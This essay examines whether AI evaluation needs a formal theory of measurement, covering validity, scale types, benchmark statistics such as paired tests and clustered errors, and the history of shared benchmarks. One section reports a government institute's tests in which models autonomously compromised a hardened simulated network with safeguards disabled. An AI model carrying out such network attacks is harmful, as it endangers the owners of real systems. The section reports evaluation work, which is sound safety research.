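# Does AI need a formal theory of measurement, or are observation and statistics enough?

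## What does it mean to ask whether AI needs a theory of measurement?

Developers, researchers and regulators learn what an AI system can do mainly by testing it. To compare systems, they usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They run the systems on the tasks, count the successes and apply ordinary statistics to the counts. A theory of measurement would add an account of what must be true of a property, and of a procedure, for the resulting numbers to represent that property. Physicists and psychologists argued about such theories for much of the twentieth century, and AI researchers have now begun to debate them too.

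Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions. System A answers 820 of them correctly and system B answers 790. People draw at least four claims from a result like this, and each reaches further beyond the count than the one above it:

- A scored higher today.
- A would score higher on fresh questions of the same kind.
- A reasons better.
- A is safe to deploy.

Checking a claim about today's score takes only counting and a correct answer key, but a claim about fresh questions concerns a test that nobody has run. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the questions in the test "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger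 because it includes the chance variation in which questions ended up in the test. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Saying "A reasons better" shifts the claim from questions to a property of the system. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that benchmark scores alone measure at best how a model performs on a given dataset and learning problem, and that concluding more requires additional assumptions. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) criticize people for skipping this step when they infer general reasoning from graduate-level exam questions.

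"A is safe to deploy" adds a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and to whom. It is also no longer a comparison with B. A could beat B on every test and both could still be unsafe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) goes through the same steps with a medical trial. Suppose 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 per cent on the standard one. The higher survival rate is a description of these patients. The claim that the treatment would do better among patients at large is an inference, and needs at least a significance test. The claim that the treatment is superior is an evaluation, and depends on whether three-year survival is the right thing to compare, given side effects, cost and access.

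Mistakes also affect different people depending on how a benchmark is used. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes using a benchmark to steer research from using it to certify that a system is ready. A team that misreads a score while building a model usually wastes its own training run. When a system passes a certification test it should have failed, the mistake usually harms people who had no part in the testing.

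### Readings, constructs and scales

A nurse who reads 38.5 on a thermometer and concludes that the patient has a fever is inferring the patient's state from the thermometer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes instrument indications, or readings, from measurement outcomes, which are claims about the object being measured. An outcome usually includes a unit and an estimate of uncertainty, such as that a mass is 20±1 grams with a probability of 68 per cent. Inferring an outcome from a reading requires assumptions about the object, the instrument and the surroundings. For instance, a measuring rod lengthens in the heat, so a careful user corrects for temperature. People who model the measurement process differently can infer different outcomes from identical readings.

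The 820 is a reading that, strictly, describes a file of marked answers. To draw a conclusion about system A from it, an evaluator has to assume that A had not seen the questions in its training data, that the wording of the prompts did not happen to suit A, and that the marking script accepted correct answers in unusual formats. Evaluators publish most scores without stating assumptions of this kind.

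An engineer can read a system's energy use off a meter, but people have to infer its reasoning ability from its behaviour. A property that has to be inferred in this way is called a construct. Honesty is a construct, and so are the "safety" and "robustness" that developers test for before release. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with such constructs in mind and found that very few offer rigorous evaluations of capability.

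Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements under the same conditions give the same result. If A answers the same 1,000 questions tomorrow, it may score 811 or 826, since language models commonly choose their words partly at random. The textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2026), by Truong and Koyejo, expresses reliability statistically as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the systems. The rest comes from the questions, from interactions between particular systems and particular questions, and from noise.

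Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. A score can be highly reliable and still not be valid. For example, evaluators often use one language model to grade the answers of others, and some of these graders favour an answer because of its place in the list. A grader that does so every time will produce repeatable results, and Truong and Koyejo warn that an analysis of reliability can miss the fault entirely. For A and B, the evidence for validity would have to show that the questions require reasoning and that A did not get its extra 30 by recalling answers. Some philosophers want a stricter definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the results.

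Numbers also differ in how much information they convey. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four types by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. He also listed which statistics are permissible for each type, a rule that many statisticians never accepted. The AI examples in the table follow *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025).

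| Scale type | What the numbers carry | Changes that lose nothing | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Labels only | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Code numbers for types of model architecture |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Places on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Comparable differences | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | A capability score with an arbitrary zero point |
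| Ratio | Comparable ratios | Multiplying by a positive number | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

Celsius is an interval scale. Its zero is arbitrary, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. Ratios do make sense on the Kelvin scale, whose zero is absolute zero.

The 820's scale type depends on what one takes it to measure. As a count of correct answers, it supports ratios: A got about 4 per cent more right than B. As a measure of reasoning ability, it is ordinal at most, until somebody shows otherwise. Moving from 790 to 820 removes one error in seven, while moving from 960 to 990 removes three in four. Both moves add 30 correct answers, but we can't tell from the count alone whether they are equal steps in ability. We also need to distinguish the level, which is the score itself, from the ranking, which is the order of the systems by score, because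 evidence that supports ranking A above B may leave the level with no clear meaning.

### Three traditions with one name

At least three bodies of work are called measurement theory, and people who disagree about whether AI needs one do not always mean the same one. Specialists have not settled what such a theory should cover, and *Measurement* (2022), an entry for an encyclopedia of scientific theory, concludes that this is "still a moving target".

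The representational theory starts from relations between things. For example, anyone can check whether one rod is at least as long as another by holding them side by side. Let *a* ≽ *b* mean "*a* is at least as long as *b*". A scale is then a function *f* that gives every rod a number such that *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) exactly when *a* ≽ *b*. Rods can also be laid end to end, and the number for the combined rod can equal the sum of the two separate numbers. Theorists such as Patrick Suppes and David Krantz state axioms about these relations, such as transitivity (if *a* ≽ *b* and *b* ≽ *c*, then *a* ≽ *c*). They then prove that a suitable *f* exists and work out how much freedom remains in choosing it, which is called the scale type. If there is only an order, any increasing function of *f* would serve as well. When end-to-end addition also holds, only the unit remains to be chosen. To apply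 the theory to AI, one would replace the rods with systems and "at least as long as" with "at least as capable as". The axioms may then fail, as Perrier acknowledges. If A beats B at coding, B beats A at translation, and nobody has a principled way to weigh coding against translation, then the relation is incomplete and no single number represents it.

Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests and of the unobserved traits behind the results, starts from the data. Someone who builds a test of reading comprehension writes down a model without first proving axioms about comprehension. In the model, each person has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on both (item response theory is a family of such models). They then fit the model to real answers and see how well it predicts them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good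 fit does not establish what the test measures. Psychometricians need separate evidence for that, such as whether other tests of the supposed trait agree. In comparing A and B, they would check whether A keeps its lead on reasoning tests with quite different formats. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes the general problem as linking a theoretical capability to its empirical measurement.

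Metrology is the science of units, calibration and measurement uncertainty. A grocer's scale is trustworthy because somebody checked it against a reference weight, which had been checked against a better one, in a chain that ends at a primary standard. In *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI*, Mari (2026) asks two of the metrologist's first questions about machine learning: do we know what we want to measure, and do we know how to measure it? For older systems that sort handwritten characters or filter spam, Mari considers the problems solved or well known, since true labels exist and anyone can compare the system's output with them. Mari rates the problems as partly solved and hard for generative systems that answer one question at a time, and as unsolved and very hard for chatbots in conversation. There may be no criteria on which different judges would agree.

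Measure theory is the branch of mathematics that assigns sizes to sets in a consistent way. Despite its name, it is a different subject from theories of measurement. It underlies probability, since a probability is a measure that gives the whole set of possible outcomes the size 1. It gives a precise meaning to phrases such as "the chance that A answers a randomly drawn question correctly", but it doesn't determine whether answering the question takes reasoning. For example, the number of commas in A's answers is a measurable function in the mathematician's sense, but a very poor measure of intelligence. The two subjects are easy to confuse because Perrier makes measure theory one of three pillars of the proposed theory for AI, alongside the representational theory and the pairing of metrology with psychometrics.

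### Four answers

One answer is that AI needs no formal theory of measurement and that ordinary practice suffices. Perrier considers and replies to this objection, which asks why we can't observe AI systems and analyse the results statistically, as people do with any other phenomenon. In its pure form, this view is found more in the field's daily habits than in any author's work. The nearest thing to a defender is the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that benchmarks "followed no scientific principles" and drove the field forward all the same. But Hardt attributes much of this to luck and doubts that it will last, and a book with the same title, Hardt (2025), is meant to supply the missing science.

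A larger group thinks that theories borrowed from other sciences are enough. Salaudeen and colleagues clearly belong to this group, and build a framework for AI evaluation around the concept of validity. Chouldechova and colleagues take their framework from the social sciences. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, fit the group less clearly. They draw on psychometrics, but argue that its models describe human test-takers, whose mistakes are roughly random, and that evaluators must adapt these models to systems whose mistakes shift systematically with phrasing and context.

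Perrier holds that AI needs its own theory of measurement, one that would cover everything from the voltage in a chip to the behaviour of systems among people. The theory would draw mostly on old ideas. The new parts would be the single framework and the claim that, until somebody builds it, AI evaluations will keep producing results that can't be compared with each other.

The remaining answer, which concerns the limits of measurement more than its foundations, is that measurement is not the right way to settle some questions of oversight. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies and governments present evaluations as though they were technical standards, which implies expert consensus. They say this shifts authority from regulators and from specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection to AI experts, many of whom work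 at the firms that sell the systems. Gasser and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, call measurement unstable, though not useless, because developers and models adapt to the tests. They add that technical expertise alone cannot answer the most important questions, which are about what AI does to people and whose interests measurement serves. One can accept this answer and still give any of the other three for the questions that remain.

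### What "needed" can mean

"Needed" has at least three senses in this debate. In the most demanding sense, we can know nothing about AI systems without a theory of measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* record a precursor of this view, the physicist Lord Kelvin's dictum that knowledge one cannot put into numbers is of a poor sort. But Kelvin was speaking of measurement, and a person can measure without a theory of it, just as someone who has counted 820 and 790 already knows something without one.

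Alternatively, a theory may be necessary only for particular claims. Jo and Wilson argue, for example, that reading a score as evidence of capability already presupposes some theory of what being capable means. On this view, someone could say "A scored higher today" without a theory but would need one to say "A reasons better".

The third sense concerns science as a collective effort. Laboratories may each learn a good deal about their own systems from their own tests and still be unable to combine their findings. Perrier gives the example of a research group that declares one system more interpretable than another using its own measure, which nobody has validated and nobody else can compare with anything. In this sense, one could deny that anyone needs a theory to rank system A above system B today, and still think the field needs one to compare A with a system tested on different questions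 in 2030.

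## How much can observation and ordinary statistics establish about an AI system?

Observation and statistics work best when a claim stays close to what a person can see or count. Many important claims about AI systems are of this kind, including some about danger. People who think ordinary practice is enough can point to these claims and to statistical methods, most of them decades old, for generalizing from the cases people have checked to those they haven't.

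### What one success shows

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether advanced AI models can break into simulated computer networks on their own. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, although the network's designers had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

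"GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise a hardened network" is a claim about what is possible, so one genuine instance proves it. Nobody has to define hacking ability, decide whether it is one trait or several, or put it on a scale. The main thing to rule out is luck. A guesser gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so one right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. But a model can't plausibly guess its way through the linked steps of a network attack, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs.

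The claim must include the conditions of the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article about the results, lists several. The testers had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public version. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. The testers also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no login details, but in effect they began like an attacker who already has a foothold. So the runs show that these models can take over such a network from a foothold, with safeguards off and nobody responding. They don't show that the models could have got in from outside, and the institute plans to test the two starting points separately next time. This correction is serious, but making it required only a careful record of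 the test, not a theory of measurement.

It also matters whether a figure describes the best run or a typical one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the medians were 15.4 hours and $168. The fastest run is the right evidence for what the model can do, but the median is a better guide to what somebody running it should expect.

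Some safety decisions need only a claim about what is possible. The institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached "Critical", the top cybersecurity tier in the company's risk framework. According to Thesis9, one criterion for that tier is that a model can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. A single run could in principle meet this criterion. Whether an attack that began with a foothold counts as end-to-end is a question about the criterion's wording.

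### Why absence is harder to show

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support a much weaker conclusion. Sol may have lacked the ability, but the institute acknowledges that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget of text to work with, or different prompting. Runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, for example, so its record is 11 out of 11. Even for the models that succeeded, the institute describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

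One run is enough to show that a system can do something, but to show that it can't, a tester would have to rule out every other way of asking, every extra tool and every larger budget. This is awkward for safety, because a developer who wants to release a model usually needs to show what it can't do.

Statistics can help when the question is how often something happens rather than whether it can happen at all. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

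(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would produce such a record at most 5 per cent of the time. At a rate just under 1 in 1,000, which the record doesn't rule out, a system that handles a million requests a day could fail on almost a thousand of them.

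The same arithmetic works for successes. GPT-6.2 Astra had no failures in 12 runs. The shortcut is rough for so few runs, but the exact equation gives, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below 22 per cent and therefore a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network under these conditions.

The rule rests on assumptions that are easy to break:

- **The trials are independent.** Suppose the 3,000 trials are really 300 prompts, each run ten times. If the system responds in the same way every time it sees a given prompt, there are only 300 separate pieces of evidence, and the limit rises to 1 in 100.
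- **The trials resemble actual use.** A clean record on ordinary requests doesn't limit the failure rate on requests that an attacker has chosen because they cause failures.
- **The checker notices failures.** If the checker misses half of them at random, the true limit is twice as high.
- **The system stays the same.** After an update, the count applies to a system that is no longer in use.

These assumptions all concern the sampling and the checking, and the rule of three needs nothing more when anyone can recognize the failure, such as a program crashing. But if the failure is "gave a dishonest answer", somebody first has to define what counts as dishonest, and the rule doesn't provide that definition.

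The rule also requires more trials as the stakes rise, because the acceptable failure rate falls. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, an evaluator needs three million trials without one.

### When the outcome has its own definition

Ordinary statistics can support much stronger claims when the outcome is defined independently of the AI, as in breast cancer screening. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial, in *The Lancet*. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each examination. In the other arm, an AI program first scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of mammography software, one radiologist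 then read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists in this arm also had the program's output to assist them.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the findings. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the standard arm. Interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard arm. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. It was 80.5 per cent in the AI arm (6.4 out of 7.95) and 73.8 per cent in the standard arm. If AI support made no difference to sensitivity, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 per cent of the time. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both arms, so the extra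 detections did not bring more false alarms. The reading workload fell by 44 per cent with AI support.

This comparison relies on very little theory. A pathologist can confirm a tumour from a tissue sample without consulting the AI program. Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike on average, so we can attribute the difference to the new way of reading without a model of how the program represents images or what makes a good radiologist. The figures are counts of women, so we can take ratios of them without any argument about scale types.

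The results also have limits. The ratio of interval cancers between the two arms was 0.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with either a large fall in interval cancers or a modest rise. The researchers could conclude only that AI-supported reading was not worse than standard reading by more than a margin they had set. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. They also tested version 1.7 of the program. The study of mammography software compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of an AI model on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, against 87.1 per cent for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Finding out how many lives the program saves, or how the newest version performs in a clinic,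 would take more trials and longer follow-up, but these are still questions about things that people can count.

Someone who favours ordinary practice can conclude from this that it is generally better to measure the outcome you care about than the ability that is supposed to produce it. Sánchez describes another trial that shows why this can be wise. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on a set of diagnostic cases, and physicians without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent. Anyone predicting the physicians' performance from the model's ability would have expected a large gain, but the researchers tested the physicians and didn't find one.

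The policy has limits, however. Cancers turn up in only a few women per 1,000, which is why the Swedish researchers needed so many participants. People who want to know whether an AI system might cause a rare disaster can't run the equivalent trial. In many other cases, such as judging legal advice or honesty, there is nothing like a pathologist's report to check against. In the GPT-4 trial, too, somebody had to decide what counts as good diagnostic reasoning before anyone could score it.

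### From the questions asked to others like them

Most AI tests use questions with an answer key, and the standard tool for these is the holdout method. Developers set aside part of their data, train a system on the rest, and then score it on the part they set aside. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain what people can conclude from this method.

Let the test have *n* questions, with *x*ᵢ as a question, *y*ᵢ as its correct answer and *f*(*x*ᵢ) as the system's answer. Let ℓ be a scoring rule that gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical error is the average over the test:

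R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

System A's 820 right answers out of 1,000 give it an empirical error of 0.18, and system B's 790 give it 0.21. The expected error is the average over the whole population that the questions came from:

R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)]

Here *X* is a randomly drawn question and *Y* is its answer. Nobody can observe the expected error directly, because that would take an unlimited supply of questions. The expected error corresponds to "generalized accuracy" in the NIST report.

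The empirical error is a valid measure of the expected error under three conditions. The test questions must be independent of the system, which rules out questions it was trained on. They must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them for the average error to be stable. Evaluators can then use the empirical error to compare systems or training methods on the same problem. Freiesleben and Zezulka concede that "little measurement theory is required" in this setting, because the task is statistical estimation, but they hold that broader conclusions need further assumptions.

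How much observation and ordinary statistics can establish about an AI system depends on how well their conditions fit the case. Suppose a bank wants to know how often a program misreads the handwritten amounts on its cheques. It can draw 1,000 of last month's cheques at random and have clerks check the program's readings. The conditions fit here because the population is real, the draw is random, and the error rate is what the bank wants to know. A company could do the same with a random sample of its customers' requests to a chatbot, as long as its staff can agree on which replies are correct.

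Benchmark questions for language models rarely come from a draw of this kind. Experts write them, or researchers collect them from exams and websites. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, deals with this by supposing that the questions come from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This makes the mathematics work, but the population has no description beyond "questions like these". An estimate of A's error on such questions is still useful, for instance for predicting its score on a second batch from the same authors, but it is less useful for predicting how A will handle the questions people ask it at work. If A's training data included some of the test questions, a larger sample of the same questions won't remove the bias.

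### Error bars for 820 and 790

Whether there are enough questions is something that statistics can answer well. The standard error of a score is the typical size of the gap between the score and the true average, when chance is the only cause of the gap. If *s̄* is the share of right answers, Miller gives its standard error as:

SE = √(*s̄*(1 − *s̄*)/*n*)

The standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000), or 1.21 percentage points, for A and 1.29 points for B. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, so A's runs from 79.6 to 84.4 per cent and B's from 76.5 to 81.5. The intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude that A's lead could easily be due to chance.

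The simplest way to test the lead itself is to treat the two scores as unrelated and combine their errors:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = 1.77 points

The 3-point gap is then 1.69 standard errors. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. That requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, so A's lead is not statistically significant.

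This calculation would be the right one if A and B had answered different questions. In fact they answered the same ones, and the totals of 820 and 790 leave out how often they agreed. Suppose that the full results look like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 730 | 90 | 820 |
| A wrong | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

For a paired analysis, give each question a difference *d*: +1 if only A got it right, −1 if only B did, and 0 if they did equally well. The average difference is (90 − 60)/1,000, which is the same 3 points as before. Its standard error is:

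SE(paired) = √(Var(*d*)/*n*) = √(0.149/1,000) = 1.22 points

The gap is now 2.46 standard errors, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. So A's lead is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level in the paired analysis but not in the unpaired one, although both use the same scores.

The paired error is smaller because A and B mostly get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 314 questions instead of 150, and the paired error would also have been 1.77 points. A simpler check is to assume that the systems are equally good, so that each of the 150 disagreements is like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would then occur less than 2 per cent of the time. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

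The paired method requires knowing which questions each system got right, but developers often publish only totals. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for such tests, therefore uses an unpaired analysis for a table that Meta published in 2024. The table gives nine models' scores on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, and with a 5 per cent threshold about two of these would look significant by chance even if all the models were equal. After a correction for this, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. A paired analysis would probably have found fewer doubtful gaps, but the totals alone could not support every place in the ranking.

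### Related questions and repeated answers

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent of each other, which many benchmarks violate. Some reading tests ask a dozen or more questions about each passage. A system that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong, so 1,000 such questions carry less information than 1,000 separate ones. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the simple formula:

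SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

The sum covers every pair of different questions *i* and *j* from the same group, counted in both orders. A pair adds to the error when its scores are both above or both below average. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If they always match, each group counts as a single observation.

The correction can be large. Miller applied it to scores from models made by the AI company Anthropic. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was about three times the simple one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10 per cent larger. If the correction raised the paired error for A and B by more than about a quarter, the 3-point lead would again be insignificant.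 A reader can't tell from the totals of 820 and 790 alone whether the questions came in groups.

Randomness in the answers also adds to the error. Evaluators can reduce this part by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds in total, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and only adding new questions reduces that.

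The same theory can help people plan a test. Miller calculates that, under some reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 3-point difference at the 5 per cent threshold. A and B disagree somewhat more often than these assumptions imply, so comparing them would take about 1,300 questions. With 1,000 questions, a test of two systems like them would miss a true 3-point difference about three times in ten. An evaluator who finds no significant difference on a short test again has only weak evidence that no difference exists.

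Miller also shows how these tools can reverse a first impression. Two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought, take three tests. Dreadnought wins two of them by about 3 points each, and Galleon wins the other by 2.5 points, so Dreadnought looks better overall. But only Galleon's win, on 5,000 mathematics questions, is statistically significant. Dreadnought's wins are not, because one comes from a test with only 164 questions and the other from a test that repeats each problem in several languages.

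### Evaluations as experiments

Standard errors account only for chance, but a test can go wrong in many other ways. The testers may give one system more time than another, or phrase the questions in a way that happens to suit it. Chandrahas points out that Meta's table doesn't show whether all nine scores came from the same testing procedure or some came from the developers' own reports, and no significance test can correct for such a difference. But scientists in other fields have ordinary remedies for similar problems, such as control groups, fixed procedures, complete records and repetition by other people.

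In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) treats AI safety tests as experiments. Batalis recommends asking two questions that students learn to ask about any scientific paper, which are what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. Suppose that treated cells contain less of a certain protein than untreated cells. The researchers may want to say that the treatment stops cells from making the protein. The measurement is sound, but it doesn't support that claim, because the cells might be making as much protein as before and breaking it down faster.

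AI test scores can also be ambiguous. Batalis asks the reader to name the capital of Laos, and then to pick it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Many people who fail the first task will pass the second, so a high score on a multiple-choice test may reflect knowledge of the answers or only the ability to pick them from a list. Likewise, a model that can spot errors that testers added to published laboratory protocols may or may not be able to help somebody whose experiment has failed.

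Both sides of the dispute can use this argument. Biochemists did not need axioms about proteins to notice the gap in the first example, and they can close it with a few more experiments that measure production and breakdown separately. Evaluators can do the same by asking questions without the list of options, or by having people troubleshoot real experiments with and without the model. But biochemists already know what production and breakdown are and how each would show up in a measurement. Evaluators have no equally settled account of how reasoning differs from recall, so it is less clear which further experiment would distinguish them.

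Statistics can't provide that account. The paired calculation for A and B uses only the 1,000 differences in score, so it gives an error of 1.22 points whether the questions test logic, trivia or spelling. If A had memorized the answers to the 90 questions that only it got right, its lead would be just as statistically significant. Miller leaves the merits of particular benchmarks aside, but describes the idea of a super-population as a way to study the "underlying *skill*" that a test is meant to measure. The formulas estimate the average score on questions from that population. We need a further argument to show that this average reflects a skill, and which one.

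The AI Security Institute has a similar problem with its simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier network called The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended. The institute is confident that Zero Energy is significantly harder, but according to Thesis9 it can't put a precise number on the difference. It can count the successful runs on each network, but those counts don't measure difficulty on a common scale.

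## Why have benchmarks worked without a theory, and for which decisions is that enough?

The best argument for doing without a theory of measurement is that machine learning improved for decades without a common scale of difficulty or ability. Researchers agreed on a task, shared the data and tried to beat each other's scores.

### From demonstrations to shared tasks

Before the late 1980s, people working on speech and language technology mostly judged systems by watching demonstrations. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), one senior researcher recalled the performance metric of those days as "Oh my God it does that?" According to the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, a report on a December 1988 meeting, even groups that tried to evaluate their own work could often compare a system only with its earlier versions.

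The US defence research agency DARPA began to change this in 1987. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) presents the new method as a response to the engineer John Pierce, who had accused the field of living on "glamour" and deceit. Each programme had a detailed task definition, shared data and an objective metric, which NIST applied as a neutral party. Participants also had to explain their methods to each other. According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at the meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the arrangement began as insurance against fraud and turned out to speed up communication and let newcomers in.

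Accounts differ on how the shared task affected funding. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits DARPA's Charles Wayne with restarting American funding by emphasizing evaluation. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that DARPA's first speech benchmark helped cause a long funding drought, because the best AI did no better on it than simple statistical approaches. Either way, the shared task became the normal way to compare systems.

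### The rule that everyone broke

The holdout method requires test questions that are independent of the system, so the textbook rule is to leave the test set unused until the end. Researchers instead put their test sets online, and developers checked version after version against them. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. That figure excludes unpublished runs.

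Suppose a team builds 100 variants of a system, each with a true accuracy of 79 per cent, and scores them all on the same 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.29 points. If the variants make unrelated mistakes, the best score will typically be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or roughly 82 per cent, and the team could announce a 3-point improvement that doesn't exist. Real variants share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but a whole field can repeat the process for years.

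Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They shouldn't have worked according to the statistical theory of the time, but competition on a single public test set produced the best image classifiers of the 2010s.

### Fresh images, old ranking

If reuse had spoiled the scores, testing models on new images should show it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ImageNet, the test at the centre of that competition, requires a model to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The researchers followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and paid online workers to select the ones that showed each class. They then tested models from a decade of research on 2,000 new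 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| ImageNet model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the drop was about as large as the field's gains over five years. The ranking of the models hardly changed, except among those that were nearly tied.

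The newest models' scores dropped least on the new tests, although overfitting to the old ones should have hurt them most, because their developers had the longest time to adapt. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that adaptation had lowered every model's score by about the same amount, but they think the drop came mainly from a slight difference in the images.

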